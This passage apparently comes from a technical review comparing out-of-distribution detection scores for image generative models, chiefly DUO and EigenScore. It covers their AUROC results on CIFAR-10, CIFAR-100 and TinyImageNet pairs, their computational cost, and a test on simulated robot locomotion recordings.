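DDPM-OOD performs respectably on average but close to chance on both CIFAR pairs. When the model is trained on CIFAR-10, EigenScore and DUO give a CIFAR-100 image a higher score than a CIFAR-10 image in about seven of eight comparisons. When it is trained on CIFAR-100, they rank the two images correctly in only about two of three. The AUROCs for the two directions add up to about 1.5, against 1.01 for Glow's likelihood, so these newer scores depend much more on what the model has learned. The weaker result after training on CIFAR-100 may arise because its hundred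 classes cover more kinds of photographs, so fewer other images look unusual to the model, but the experiments don't test this.

Most of DUO's gain on these pairs comes from sensitivity. For the CIFAR-10 model tested on CIFAR-100, sensitivity alone has an AUROC of 0.861, and adding the error raises it to 0.876. The error contributes more on other pairs, and sensitivity alone averages 0.856 over all twelve.

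DUO and EigenScore are practically tied on the two CIFAR pairs. Each test used 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar images, so each AUROC has a standard error of 0.01 to 0.02, about as large as the differences between the two methods. DUO leads by 0.835 to 0.794 in a separate near-distribution average, but almost all of that lead comes from the two pairs that use TinyImageNet as unfamiliar data for the CIFAR models. DUO averages 0.904 on those pairs, and EigenScore averages 0.827.

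TinyImageNet may also be an easier test than it looks. Heng and colleagues' detector, the one that responded to blur from resizing, scores above 0.99 on both TinyImageNet pairs but about 0.5 on both CIFAR pairs. Some crude feature seems to set TinyImageNet apart, perhaps a trace left by shrinking its images to 32 × 32 pixels.

The EigenScore paper reports higher averages for the method, 0.869 over the twelve pairs and 0.849 over the near pairs, where it would be ahead of DUO. Shoushtari and colleagues tuned the noise levels and the averaging method on a validation set. With fixed settings, they got 0.834 over the twelve pairs, close to the 0.838 in the later benchmark.

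DUO's automatic choices don't always suit the anomaly. For faces under the CIFAR-100 model, the denoising error alone has an AUROC of 0.697, and combining it with sensitivity lowers that to 0.544. The AUROC rose to 0.769 when Javid and colleagues had DUO select its layer and noise levels using a separate sample of faces, so the rotated photographs it normally uses are evidently a poor guide to which layer will detect faces.

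DUO is the fastest method in the table. It runs the network 197 times per image, compared with about 7,000 times for EigenScore, 10,000 for LMD and once for a plain autoencoder. DUO uses 192 of its runs for the nudges, and these don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel.

Javid and colleagues also tried DUO on recordings of simulated walking and running robots. Models trained on recordings of mixed quality detected random movements almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.997. On recordings of moderately skilled movement, which resemble part of the training data, the AUROCs were between 0.513 and 0.579.
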